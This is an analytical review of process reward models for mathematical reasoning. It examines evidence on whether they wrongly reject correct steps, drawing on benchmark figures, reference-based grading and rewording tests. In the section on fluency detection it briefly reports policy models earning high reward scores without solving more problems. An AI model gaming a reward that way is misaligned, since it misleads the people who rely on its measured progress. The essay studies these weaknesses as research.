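Xie and colleagues have the PRM revise its own training labels. They train it on the rollout labels, let it score the same steps again and replace any label that differs from the new score by more than a set amount. In one of their examples, a solution converts the base-3 number 212 to 23. A PRM that trained on plain rollout labels gave this step 40 out of 100, and the one that trained on the revised labels gave it 89. (The example is not entirely clean. The conversion is right, but the printed line writes the last term as 1 and then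 adds 2.)

Base conversion is a routine topic, so the PRM had probably seen many similar steps with good labels and could recognise a stray bad one. It has fewer such examples for a rare step. If most of the few complement arguments in the training data are labelled 0, the PRM will learn to score them low, its scores will agree with the labels, and the procedure will leave those labels in place. The procedure works best when bad labels are scattered at random, but errors caused by a completer's inability to follow a certain method are not random.

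The same team's second correction applies before training. A language model checks each successful continuation and discounts it if the completer reached the answer by explicitly revising or negating the step in question. This removes false acceptances, but it can only lower labels. It might even cause a false rejection if the completer abandons the pairing idea for calculus and the checking model misclassifies the switch as a correction.

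### Comparing steps with a reference solution

*Math-Shepherd* compared its labels with those from two older, cruder methods on the same 160 steps from GSM8K. The first method marked a step as correct if it matched the meaning of any step in the reference solutions, using a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. It was right for 61% or 76% of steps, depending on the model. The second marked a step as correct if its number exactly matched one in the reference solutions, and it was right for 75%. *Math-Shepherd*'s labels, which came from rollouts, were right for 85% when the completer was similar in size to the more accurate of the two matching models.

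This kind of matching can reject correct steps from a different method. One step in the complement argument is that the average subset has 5 elements. The calculus solution has no such step, so a program that looks for a match would have no basis for accepting the complement step.

Rizvi and colleagues designed SPARE to be more flexible. A language model reads the problem, the reference solution and the new solution together. For each step, it identifies the relevant parts of the problem, the reference and the rest of the new solution, explains its reasoning, and then labels the step as correct or incorrect. A step may correspond to several reference steps or to none. The model also receives five worked examples of such an evaluation. The method uses less than half as many tokens as rollouts.

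The team says that SPARE allows for different surface forms "without penalizing alternate but valid solution paths". If the calculus solution is the reference, the pairing step can match no reference steps and still get a positive label. But the reference then gives the labelling model little help, so the label depends on whether the model can follow the pairing argument without it.

On the hand-labelled solutions, SPARE's comparison with a reference was about as accurate overall as rollouts, but it rejected fewer correct steps and missed more wrong ones. It accepted 84% of the correct steps that needed at most one reference step and 81% of those that needed several comparisons, compared with 67% and 51% for rollouts. It caught 70% and 67% of the wrong steps, while rollouts caught 85% and 87%. The team suggests combining the two methods. Steps with no match are not a separate category in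 the results, so the claim about alternative paths is still untested.

### Grading proofs against several references

Research on grading complete proofs has dealt with alternative methods more directly. The graders in this research give one mark to a whole proof, but a developer who labels steps using reference solutions has to make the same choices about them.

One remedy is to collect more reference solutions. For *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) gathered many solutions to olympiad problems from an online forum and had a language model group them by their main ideas. The model finds the group that shares the most main ideas with a new proof, in the same order. It then divides seven points among the steps of that group's representative solution and marks the new proof accordingly. If the forum solutions include a complement argument, the model will mark a proof that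 uses one against that argument rather than the calculus solution.

If nobody on the forum used the method, the model still has to choose a group, because its instructions don't let it answer that none matches. Ties go to the group listed first. A new method may then be marked against a reference that shares none of its ideas. One variant reduces this risk by giving points for milestones, which a proof can reach by proving an equivalent intermediate statement, but a very different proof may not prove any equivalent statement.

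RefGrader also treats a contradiction with the reference as an error in the new proof. This is logically sound, since two correct solutions to the same problem can't contradict each other. But the grader could reject a correct proof if it mistakes a difference for a contradiction, for example because the two proofs use x for different quantities.

The results give little sign of this. On 90 problems from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, every version of the grader gave 6 or 7 points out of 7 to the proofs that experts had judged correct. References mainly improved the marking of incomplete proofs, which a grader without references tended to score too highly. The average error fell from 1.76 points to about 1.2. However, a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote all 90 proofs, and the study does not report how many of them used a method that was missing from the references.

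### Marking schemes and good proofs

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested more directly whether references lower the marks of good proofs. They collected 435 proofs that three language models wrote for 145 competition problems, and experts marked each proof out of 7. For each problem, a language model wrote a marking scheme based on the reference solutions. The team compared graders with and without this material. Their best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five marks from OpenAI's o3 model, which sees both the reference and the scheme.

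Without the reference and marking scheme, o3 was too generous by 1.7 points on average to proofs that the experts had given 0 to 2 points. For proofs that the experts had given 5 to 7 points, its marks were on average 0.8 points higher with both documents than with neither. This increase is the opposite of what one would expect if graders penalised good proofs for departing from a reference, perhaps because having a solution to consult makes a grader better at recognising real progress.

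This is good evidence against the general worry, but we can learn little about unusual proofs from an average over good ones. Most of the good proofs may have followed a standard route. If a few used a different method and lost points because of the reference, gains for the others could easily hide that loss in the average.

The wording of the grader's instructions also affects the marks. One scheme, for a problem about the roots of a polynomial, expects a pigeonhole argument, worth two points, and a lemma, also worth two, that the solver may prove with either Rolle's theorem or Descartes's rule of signs. Ma and colleagues compared a flexible instruction, which lets the grader match valid alternative approaches to equivalent parts of the scheme, with a strict one, which penalises deviations. o3's average mark was almost exactly the same as the experts' with the flexible instruction, but 0.3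 points too low with the strict one.

The strict instruction lowered the marks given by two other models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by a similar amount. These models had been marking too high, so the instruction made them more accurate. A developer with a weaker grader therefore has a reason to choose the instruction that is worse for alternative methods. The study doesn't show whether the lost marks came from proofs with unusual methods or from incomplete proofs that deserved lower marks, though with the weaker models they probably often came from incomplete proofs.

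Ma and colleagues also inspected 50 proofs on which ProofGrader's marks differed substantially from the experts'. The grader gave too few points about as often as too many. When it gave too few, it had typically penalised an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof, counted one flaw twice or deducted points because very small steps lacked a justification. The last error resembles the pencil-and-paper rule for PRM800K and could affect a terse proof by any method. They do not list unfamiliar methods among the typical causes.

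The experts were told to credit novel methods and to treat the marking scheme as a guide rather than a checklist, but they still marked with the same scheme that ProofGrader used. When the team gave the grader a different scheme for the same problem, its marks agreed less well with the experts'. If a scheme led both the experts and the grader to undervalue a method, both would give it a low mark, and comparing their marks would not reveal the error.

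## What happens when the solution comes from a different model

A PRM often trains on one model's solutions and then scores another's. The second model may lay out its work differently, skip different steps or use different methods, and the PRM may reject correct steps because its training data contained few like them. This would be an effect of distribution shift, a difference between the problems or solutions a checker trains on and those it scores.

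The effect of the source model is hard to isolate because changing the model usually changes other things too. Weaker models make more errors, and researchers often test newer models on harder problems. *ProcessBench* includes 41 solutions that Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, wrote for grade-school problems, and 37 of them contain an error. A checker that recognised this model's style and rejected everything it wrote would be right 90% of the time, but it would reject all four correct solutions. To attribute false rejections to the source model, a study would have to hold problem difficulty and the number of errors fixed.

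### How often PRMs reject correct solutions

Zheng and colleagues tested six PRMs on solutions by twelve Llama and Qwen models. The first four columns of figures below give the share of fully correct solutions in which each PRM flagged an error. The fifth is an estimate of the OlympiadBench figure if only the length of the solutions had changed from GSM8K. It assumes that the PRM rejected each correct step at its GSM8K rate and that its mistakes were independent. The last column gives the share of faulty OlympiadBench solutions in which the PRM found the first error.

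| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | OlympiadBench, from length alone | OlympiadBench, errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 8% | 18% | 29% | 27% | 14% | 15% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 1% | 28% | 57% | 55% | 2% | 8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 2% | 20% | 49% | 48% | 3% | 10% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 29% | 35% | 74% | 67% | 44% | 15% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17% | 31% | 68% | 58% | 27% | 18% |
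| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 5% | 10% | 13% | 14% | 8% | 36% |

All six PRMs rejected a larger share of correct solutions when the problems were harder. This is partly because harder problems have longer solutions, and a solution passes only if the PRM accepts every step. Correct solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. But length explains almost none of the increase for the two RLHFlow PRMs. These rates cover only correct solutions, so the increase isn't due to the greater number of faulty solutions in the harder sets.

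The usual summary score hides most of these differences. *ProcessBench* combines two accuracies into

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the share of faulty solutions in which the checker finds the first error and b is the share of correct solutions it accepts. On OlympiadBench, Skywork-PRM-7B has an F1 of 22.9, the Math-Shepherd PRM 24.8, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a checker, 21.2. The scores look similar, yet the three reject 68%, 29% and 8% of correct solutions respectively. All three find few errors, and a low value of a limits F1 whatever the value of b. With a at 15%, as for the Math-Shepherd PRM, accepting every correct solution would raise F1 only from 24.8 to about 26.

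Researchers still report results this way. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a 9.2% improvement in F1 over a conventionally trained PRM. That improvement could come from fewer false rejections, more errors found, or both.

A false rejection can also lower the share of errors found, because a checker that flags a correct step before the real error gets no credit for that solution. This may be why the Skywork PRMs find so few errors on hard problems even though they are strict.

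Some of Skywork's strictness comes from the choice of cut-off. Its PRMs produce numerical scores, and *ProcessBench* used the cut-off that gave the best F1 on GSM8K for every set of problems. With the best cut-off for OlympiadBench instead, Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 52% of the correct solutions there, down from 68%, and found slightly more errors. About a quarter of its false rejections on OlympiadBench therefore came from using a cut-off suited to easier problems.

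### Separating the source model from the difficulty

Zheng and colleagues suspect that rollout labels depend too heavily on the model that generated the training solutions, and that PRMs trained on them therefore fail on steps written by other models. They report accuracies by difficulty but not by source model, so their results don't test this directly. Some comparisons in the table are still relevant.

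*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists where the training solutions for several of these PRMs came from. Skywork's came from Qwen2-Math models and a fine-tuned Llama 2. Qwen models generated 59% of the correct GSM8K solutions in *ProcessBench* and 76% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. The Skywork PRMs rejected a far larger share of the correct solutions in OlympiadBench, the harder set, which is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity with the source mattered most.

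The two RLHFlow PRMs give a closer comparison because both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained on solutions by a Mistral model and the other on solutions by a DeepSeek model. The Mistral-trained PRM rejected 57% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, and the DeepSeek-trained PRM rejected 49% of the same solutions. The source of the training solutions may explain this eight-point gap, although label quality probably differed too. Either way, the gap is small compared with the increase in rejection rate from GSM8K to OlympiadBench, which was around 50 points for both PRMs.

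The PRM trained on PRM800K is also evidence against the idea that PRMs reject correct solutions simply because a different model wrote them. A fine-tuned GPT-4 wrote all of its training solutions and none of the test solutions, yet the PRM rejected only 13% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. However, the PRM started from a Qwen mathematics model, so it may already have been exposed to the style of the Qwen solutions.

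The starting model may also affect how strict a PRM is. The released Math-Shepherd PRM, which builds on Mistral-7B, rejected 29% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same data, starting from a Qwen mathematics model, rejected only 6%. But it also found fewer of the errors, so it may simply have been more likely to accept any step.

A model can recognise correct solutions even when the problems are hard. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, which dates from 2024 like the PRMs in the table, accepted 95.6% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions and found 80.2% of the errors. It had the advantage of reasoning about the solution before giving a verdict.

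*ProcessBench* may also contain fewer unusual solutions than real use would produce. Its experts hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach to a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. Up to five experts reviewed each solution, and the team discarded those on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total. Correct solutions that use unfamiliar methods seem more likely than most to be discarded this way.

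### PRMs that accept too much

Agrawal and colleagues argue that many PRMs are mainly biased in the opposite direction, giving high scores to wrong but plausible steps. Correct steps far outnumber wrong ones in datasets such as PRM800K, and the usual training method scores each step separately, so a PRM can do well in training by tending to accept steps.

Two other benchmarks report accuracy on correct and wrong steps separately. *Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,995 flawed solutions, made by having GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions to mathematics problems. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for medical reasoning, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. Zheng, Wang and colleagues tested an existing medical PRM, Med-PRM-Reward v1.0, and one they trained on separate data from their benchmark.

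| Benchmark | PRM | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRMBench* | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| *PRMBench* | ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| *PRMBench* | ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| *PRMBench* | GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| *Socratic-PRMBench* | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 90.8% | 42.9% |
| *Socratic-PRMBench* | ReasonEval-7B | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| *Socratic-PRMBench* | Math-Shepherd | 73.3% | 56.0% |
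| *Socratic-PRMBench* | Skywork-PRM-7B | 22.7% | 93.0% |
| *MedPRMBench* | Med-PRM-Reward v1.0 | 39.9% | 83.8% |
| *MedPRMBench* | Trained on the benchmark's own data | 95.2% | 75.7% |

PRMs differ in their biases. On the same solutions in *Socratic-PRMBench*, Skywork-PRM-7B rejected more than three-quarters of the correct steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected less than a tenth. The Qwen PRM and ReasonEval-7B were lenient on both benchmarks that tested them. So whether a study finds that PRMs reject or accept too much depends a good deal on which PRMs it includes.

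Training a PRM to accept fewer wrong steps can make it reject more correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues trained the Qwen PRM further with PRISM, which rewards it for scoring a correct next step higher than a wrong one after the same opening. On *PRMBench*, the share of wrong steps it accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. If these rejections were independent, only about 26% of fully correct ten-step solutions would have every step accepted, compared with over 60% before.

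The extra false rejections fell mostly on harder problems. On *ProcessBench*, the last reported training stage raised false rejections from 3.6% to 6.2% of correct solutions on GSM8K, but from 14.5% to 27.4% on OlympiadBench. The share of OlympiadBench errors found rose only from 54.6% to 58.5%. (The paper's headings for the two accuracies appear to be swapped, so these figures follow the order that fits its description of the results.) PRISM still improved final answers in most of the team's experiments, so the stricter PRM was often more useful despite rejecting more correct work.

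### Early steps and uncommon kinds of reasoning

*Socratic-PRMBench* also compares where PRMs flag errors with where the errors are. The Math-Shepherd PRM flags errors too early, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it rejects correct steps near the start of a solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini tend to flag errors too late.

Rollout labels probably explain the early flags, since the completer has more chances to fail after an early step than after a late one. *MedPRMBench* notes that earlier researchers raised the same concern about medical PRMs. If this is the cause, the Math-Shepherd PRM would score early steps too low in solutions from any source, including the models that wrote its training solutions.

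Li and colleagues also sorted errors by the kind of reasoning involved. PRMs did worse when the flawed step restated the problem, broke it into parts or gathered relevant facts than when it drew a conclusion or combined earlier results. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's combined score was close to 80 for steps that combine earlier results and just under 60 for steps that break a problem into parts. The team suggests training datasets contain too few examples of the less common kinds of step.

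This fits the idea that PRMs misjudge rare steps, but the team did not count how often each kind of step appears in the PRMs' training data. The kinds also differ in position: the first error comes at step 1.5 on average when the flawed step restates the problem and at step 7.2 when it combines results. PRMs might struggle with early errors for reasons other than rarity, such as having little context. The combined score also mixes false rejections with missed errors, so we can't tell from it whether PRMs reject correct steps of the rarer kinds.

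### Correct steps in flawed solutions

The figures for correct steps in *Socratic-PRMBench* and *MedPRMBench* come from solutions that also contain an error. The PRM trained on *MedPRMBench* data rejected 4.8% of the correct steps in these flawed solutions, but it flagged something in only 2.0% of wholly correct solutions. Wholly correct solutions average 8.4 steps, so if the PRM had rejected their steps at the same 4.8% rate, it would have flagged something in about a third of them.

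So this PRM is far more likely to reject a correct step when the solution contains an error elsewhere. The error may lower the scores of the steps around it, or the boundary between correct and wrong steps may be less clear in those solutions. Whatever the reason, a PRM could appear to reject more correct steps from a weaker model because that model makes more mistakes, even if its writing style is familiar.

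The same caution applies to the 39.9% figure for Med-PRM-Reward v1.0, whose acceptance rate on wholly correct solutions could be higher. General-purpose models also rejected many correct steps in these flawed solutions. GPT-5.4, which had the best main benchmark score among them, accepted 74.3% of the correct steps and caught 79.0% of the wrong ones.

*MedPRMBench* also tests a much greater distribution shift. Its Qwen-based PRM was trained without step labels for mathematics, but it accepted 95.4% of correct steps on *ProcessBench* and 97.8% on *PRMBench*, about as many as on its own medical test. However, it caught only 53.1% of wrong steps on *ProcessBench* and 24.7% on *PRMBench*, compared with 75.7% in medicine. In the other direction, the best mathematical PRM in the comparison caught only 31.7% of the medical errors. Unfamiliar material can evidently make a PRM miss more errors without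 making it reject more correct steps.

A PRM's performance also depends on the model it starts from. The team gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same medical training as its Qwen-based PRM. The two did about equally well in medicine, but the Llama version scored 25.2 on *ProcessBench*, against 55.3 for the Qwen version. Because the training data were the same, the difference must come from the base models. One possible reason is that Qwen already had a better grasp of mathematics.

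### Using one model's PRM to guide another

Liu and colleagues tested PRMs as guides for models other than those that supplied the PRMs' training data. They used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 policy models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 500 problems from MATH and on the harder 2024 AIME. Besides best-of-N, they tried methods such as beam search, in which the PRM scores each new step and the policy model continues only from the highest-scoring partial solutions. Their baseline was majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no PRM.

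With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy model, searches guided by the Skywork and Qwen PRMs improved substantially as the team allowed more attempts, but searches guided by the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs did worse than majority voting. The pattern was similar with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On AIME, all the methods gained only moderately from extra attempts, even though the policy models produced many more correct answers for a PRM to choose from.

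Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs generalise poorly across policy models, but mismatch alone can't explain their results. The Qwen PRMs learned from Qwen solutions but still worked well with a Llama model. The RLHFlow PRMs did badly even though they had started from the same Llama model whose solutions they scored. The PRMs that worked well in both cases had started from Qwen mathematics models, which the team acknowledges may be part of the reason.

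A search can also fail because the PRM accepted wrong steps, so a failed search doesn't show that it rejected correct ones. In one of the team's examples, a right-angled triangle has sin D = 0.7, and the side opposite D has length 7. The solution writes sin D as the opposite side divided by the other leg instead of the hypotenuse, so it gets 10 for the length of that leg, which should be √51. The PRM gave the faulty formula a score of 0.90 and the wrong answer 0.99.

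Agrawal and colleagues' results suggest that false acceptances may do more damage when the policy model is unfamiliar to the PRM. They tested PRISM with a Qwen policy model from the same family as the PRM and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In best-of-N on MATH problems, the stricter PRM helped more with the Llama model. But the Llama model may also have made more errors for the PRM to catch. Liu and colleagues found that the Llama model solved 41.4% of their MATH problems in one attempt, fewer than a general-purpose Qwen model half its size.

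Training a separate PRM for each policy model would avoid the mismatch, but Liu and colleagues consider this too expensive. Some developers instead retrieve similar steps for the PRM to consult.

### Low scores on familiar problems

Liu and colleagues also found individual solutions in which correct steps received low scores, which they call over-criticism. One solution simplifies √242 to 11√2 by factoring 242 as 2 × 11 × 11. Every line is correct, but the scores fall from 0.90 at the start to 0.53 for the simplification and 0.46 for the answer. A cut-off of 0.5 would reject the solution at its last line.

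They found such cases on AIME problems, which the PRMs had not seen in training, and also on problems from MATH, the dataset used to train them. The over-criticism on MATH suggests that unfamiliar problems are not the whole cause. *ProcessBench* provides further evidence, since five of the six PRMs in the earlier table rejected between 18% and 35% of correct MATH solutions.

This doesn't rule out every kind of distribution shift, because a familiar problem can have an unfamiliar solution. The model that simplified √242 might have formatted its work in a way the PRM had rarely seen. But it used the standard method, so an unusual mathematical idea can't explain this false rejection. Bad rollout labels are another possible cause, and they could affect even solutions by the model that supplied the PRM's training data.

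Researchers could separate these causes by testing a PRM on new correct solutions from its own source model and on correct solutions to the same problems from other models. False rejections in the first group would suggest a problem with the labels or the PRM's ability, and any extra ones in the second group would suggest that the change of source model contributes. Liu and colleagues show with examples that over-criticism occurs on familiar problems, but they don't report how often.

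### Traces of the training solutions' length

Length provides the clearest sign that a source model influences a PRM. Liu and colleagues compared the length of the two RLHFlow PRMs' training data in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Training solutions from | Tokens per step | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral model | 46.6 | 236.9 |
| DeepSeek model | 58.4 | 333.1 |

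When the team used these PRMs to guide the same policy model with the same search budget, the PRM trained on DeepSeek solutions led to outputs nearly twice as long, even though the DeepSeek solutions in the training data were only about 40% longer. The gap may have grown because a search applies the PRM's preference again at every step. The two PRMs started from the same model, so the difference most likely comes from their training data, though the team did not vary length alone.

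One example asks for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The search with the Mistral-trained PRM stopped after 890 tokens and answered 660, which is wrong because it contains a 6. With the DeepSeek-trained PRM, the search used 2,419 tokens to try several numbers and reached the right answer, 2220. A bias toward short solutions seems to have led the Mistral-trained PRM to accept a wrong answer.

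False rejections can also coincide with long steps. In another example, two solutions to a puzzle about bags of coins both correctly arrive at 203. One spreads the final calculations over several steps and ends with a 31-token statement of the answer, which scores 0.68. The other puts the calculations and the answer in a single 283-token step, which scores 0.12. The mathematics is almost the same, so the format seems to explain the low score, but the example doesn't isolate the effect of length because the longer step also contains more claims that could have been wrong.

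### Do PRMs prefer similar responses?

A more direct way to study unfamiliarity would be to measure how much solutions resemble each other. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI-26), Chen, Wang and colleagues tried this with responses to mathematics and programming tasks. They trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code, and had each choose among responses by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

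Their measure uses a reference model F with adjustable numbers called weights. For each response s and each weight wᵢ, they compute

A(s)ᵢ = |wᵢ × ∂F(s)/∂wᵢ|.

The derivative measures how quickly the model's output changes as the weight changes. Multiplying it by the weight gives a rough estimate of how much the output would change if the weight were set to zero. The list of these values is a profile of which parts of the model matter most for the response. Two responses count as similar if their profiles point in nearly the same direction, regardless of the profiles' overall size. The team adds up the similarities over pairs made of one response from each set.

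The similarity between mathematics and code responses was 26.75 before any selection. It rose about 16%, to 30.95, when the mathematics PRM chose the mathematics responses and the code PRM chose the code responses. When only one of the PRMs chose responses, the similarity was 29.07 or 29.42, depending on which one. Chen and colleagues conclude that PRMs prefer responses with similar underlying patterns.

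This increase could mean that PRMs penalise unusual reasoning, but the measure doesn't take correctness into account. PRMs are supposed to choose correct responses, and these may resemble each other more than wrong ones do, because a solution can go wrong in many ways. Even an ideal PRM might therefore produce the same increase. A fairer test would check whether the PRM still prefers more typical responses when all of them are correct.

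The measure also compares responses with each other, not with the PRM's training data. A response can differ from the other candidates but be common in the training set. For instance, if nine of ten solutions to the sum of k·C(10, k) used the complement argument, the usual calculus solution would be the outlier. The study therefore doesn't show that PRMs reject steps that are rare in their training data.

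### Long reasoning with false starts

The writing of recent reasoning models differs more sharply from older training data. These models may try one approach, find a problem, and go back to try another, often over thousands of tokens. The solutions used to train the RLHFlow PRMs averaged only a few hundred tokens.

Older datasets also contain few examples of a model recovering from a real mistake, because the labels often stop at the first bad step. The PRM800K training data includes some reasonable approaches that failed, but few correct steps that repair an earlier error.

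Suppose a solution computes x = 2, then corrects it to x = 3 and finishes correctly. A test based on the first error would count the whole solution as faulty, even though its conclusion is well supported. A PRM might also reject the correction because it comes right after an error. The *MedPRMBench* results make this plausible, since the PRM in that study rejected correct steps more often in flawed solutions, but those solutions were not long traces with corrections.

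There is little direct evidence, and some of it points the other way. Chen and colleagues show one response with a correct answer in which the parts that rethink earlier work receive higher scores. *Socratic-PRMBench* includes solutions with errors in the steps that check or correct earlier work, and the Math-Shepherd PRM had higher combined scores on these than on the benchmark as a whole. But these solutions average just under 11 steps, much shorter than the traces that reasoning models produce.

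PRMs can still help choose among a reasoning model's answers. Chen and colleagues used their mathematics PRM to select answers on four programming benchmarks. With answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, the PRM beat majority voting by an average of 1.1 percentage points. With answers from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a conventional model of the same size, the average gain was 2.4 points. The smaller gain might reflect the PRM's difficulty with long traces, but the two models also make different errors. Better final choices also don't show how the PRM scored each step.

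Liu and colleagues report a larger gain for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 63.3% (19 of 30 problems) with a single attempt to 83.3% (25 of 30) with their best search or selection method. They don't give a majority-voting result for this model, so more attempts alone may account for much of the gain. Neither study measures how often PRMs reject correct steps in long traces.

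## What the score responds to: wording, order, length or method

Solutions from different models can differ in wording, length, order and method at once. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers edit a single solution in a way that shouldn't change its correctness, and check whether the PRM's score changes. If the score of a correct solution falls, the edit has brought it closer to being wrongly rejected.

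### Rewording a solution

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o edit solutions from *ProcessBench* in eight ways, and scored each solution before and after the edit with two 7-billion-parameter PRMs. Four of the edits change only the presentation, such as replacing "Compute the sum of the first three terms" with "Add the initial three numbers together". The other four are corruptions that break the link between the solution and its question or add an unfounded assumption.

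The table gives the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1, with the standard deviation in brackets. A solution's score is its lowest step score for the Qwen PRM and its last step score for the Skywork PRM.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
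| Reordered within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Most scores in the first four rows moved by less than 0.1, but they should have fallen clearly if PRMs simply lowered scores for unfamiliar wording. With averages and standard deviations this small, at most about one solution in twenty can have lost 0.4 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution. A fall of 0.4 would bring a score of 0.9 down to a cut-off of 0.5. Yet in the *ProcessBench* tests, the same Skywork PRM rejected 68% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. Changes in wording could explain this rate only if many of those solutions would otherwise have scored just above the cut-off.

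Near-zero starting scores seem unlikely to explain why rewording barely changed the scores. The Qwen PRM's scores fell by an average of 0.85 when the numbers in the question changed, so the solutions in that test must have averaged at least 0.85 beforehand. If the team reworded similar solutions, their scores had plenty of room to fall.

The result has limits. GPT-4o's versions differ from the originals but are probably not rare, since GPT-4o writes much like the models whose solutions PRMs train on. A student's shorthand would be a harder test. Tiwari and colleagues also inspected edited pairs by hand only if the score had changed by more than 0.5, and dropped any with a confounding fault. This is sensible, but it gave large changes more scrutiny than small ones. They don't report correct solutions separately from faulty ones, so the table gives no rate of false rejection.

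Other studies have found stronger effects of presentation. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that steps scored higher when a language model padded them without changing their meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested general reward models, which score a whole response. In the mathematics questions of an existing benchmark, the good response always had its answer in a box and the bad one always had it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced a leading model's accuracy at picking the good response from above 95% to 73%.

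Some evidence suggests that general reward models prefer common words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores that ten such models gave to single words with how often the words occur in English. More frequent words scored higher in most of the models, but the pattern weakened for two of the three kinds of prompt once the analysis controlled for how positive or negative each word was. Scoring a single word is very different from scoring a step in a proof, so I would treat this as a reason to test PRMs for the same bias, not as evidence that they have it.

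### Do PRMs only detect fluency?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". The rewording results can't show this, because a perfect verifier would have produced them too. GPT-4o's versions are about as fluent as the originals and contain the same mathematics, so neither a fluency detector nor a reasoning verifier should change its score. One could distinguish the two by making a correct solution clumsy without changing its reasoning.

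The corrupted versions are more informative, and some of them count against the team's conclusion. One type of corruption changes the numbers in the question but leaves the solution as it was. In one example, Jeff walks 8 miles to work in the question but still walks 3 miles in the solution. A pure fluency detector would give the solution the same score as before, because it is just as fluent. But the Qwen PRM's scores fell by 0.85 on average and the Skywork PRM's by 0.45.

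The Skywork PRM did much worse with unfounded assumptions, which lowered its scores by only 0.15 on average. This looks like a failure to check the reasoning, although some of the assumptions may have been harmless. In the team's example, the solution assumes that two numbers are both greater than 20 and then continues the calculation. A strict checker should penalize that assumption, but there is less reason for a PRM to do so if it estimates the chance of reaching the right answer.

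The results for swapped questions are hard to interpret because the paper gives two accounts of them. According to its text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalises a solution to the wrong question and the Qwen PRM mostly does not, but its summary statistics show a larger average fall for Qwen. Either way, both PRMs missed many corruptions, so they seem to make some real checks and skip others. The team's stronger evidence for the fluency claim comes from training runs in which policy models earned high scores without solving more problems, but this evidence concerns false acceptance rather than the rejection of correct steps.

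### Consistency with the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave an earlier description that fits these results better. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, they argue that reward model scores depend mostly on whether a solution is internally consistent, and much less on whether it follows from the question. They tested Skywork and RLHFlow reward models by removing the question, replacing it with another, changing its numbers or cutting some solution steps.

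Removing the question made little difference to best-of-N accuracy. When the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM chose among 16 solutions by a Qwen mathematics model, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 67.4% with the question, 67.2% without it and 64.7% with the wrong question. A single attempt averaged 64.4%. When an RLHFlow PRM chose among eight solutions by a small Llama model, accuracy was 33.0% with the question, 31.1% without it and 23.2% with the wrong one, which is below the Llama model's 24.8% for a single attempt.

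Even a careful human marker might judge solutions nearly as well without seeing the question. Solutions often restate the given facts in their opening lines, and all the candidates answer the same question, so a marker can spot many of the wrong ones from a slip in the algebra. The small effect of removing the question is therefore not clear evidence that PRMs don't really understand the problem, though Xu and colleagues take it as a sign of this. PRMs also do worse when given a wrong question, which shows that they use the question when they have one.

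The study provides little direct evidence about false rejection. It measures how much each edit changes the score but not whether the score rises or falls, and most of the edits make the solution wrong or incomplete, so the score should change. The team worries that models that rely on consistency may not cope with new kinds of solution. Whether they would depends on the kind of consistency they have learned. The pairing step in the complement argument is consistent with its question and with the line before it, so a PRM would have a reason to reject it only if it had learned to expect the continuation that is usual in its training data. None of these edits can show which kind of consistency a PRM has learned.

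### Adding and reordering steps

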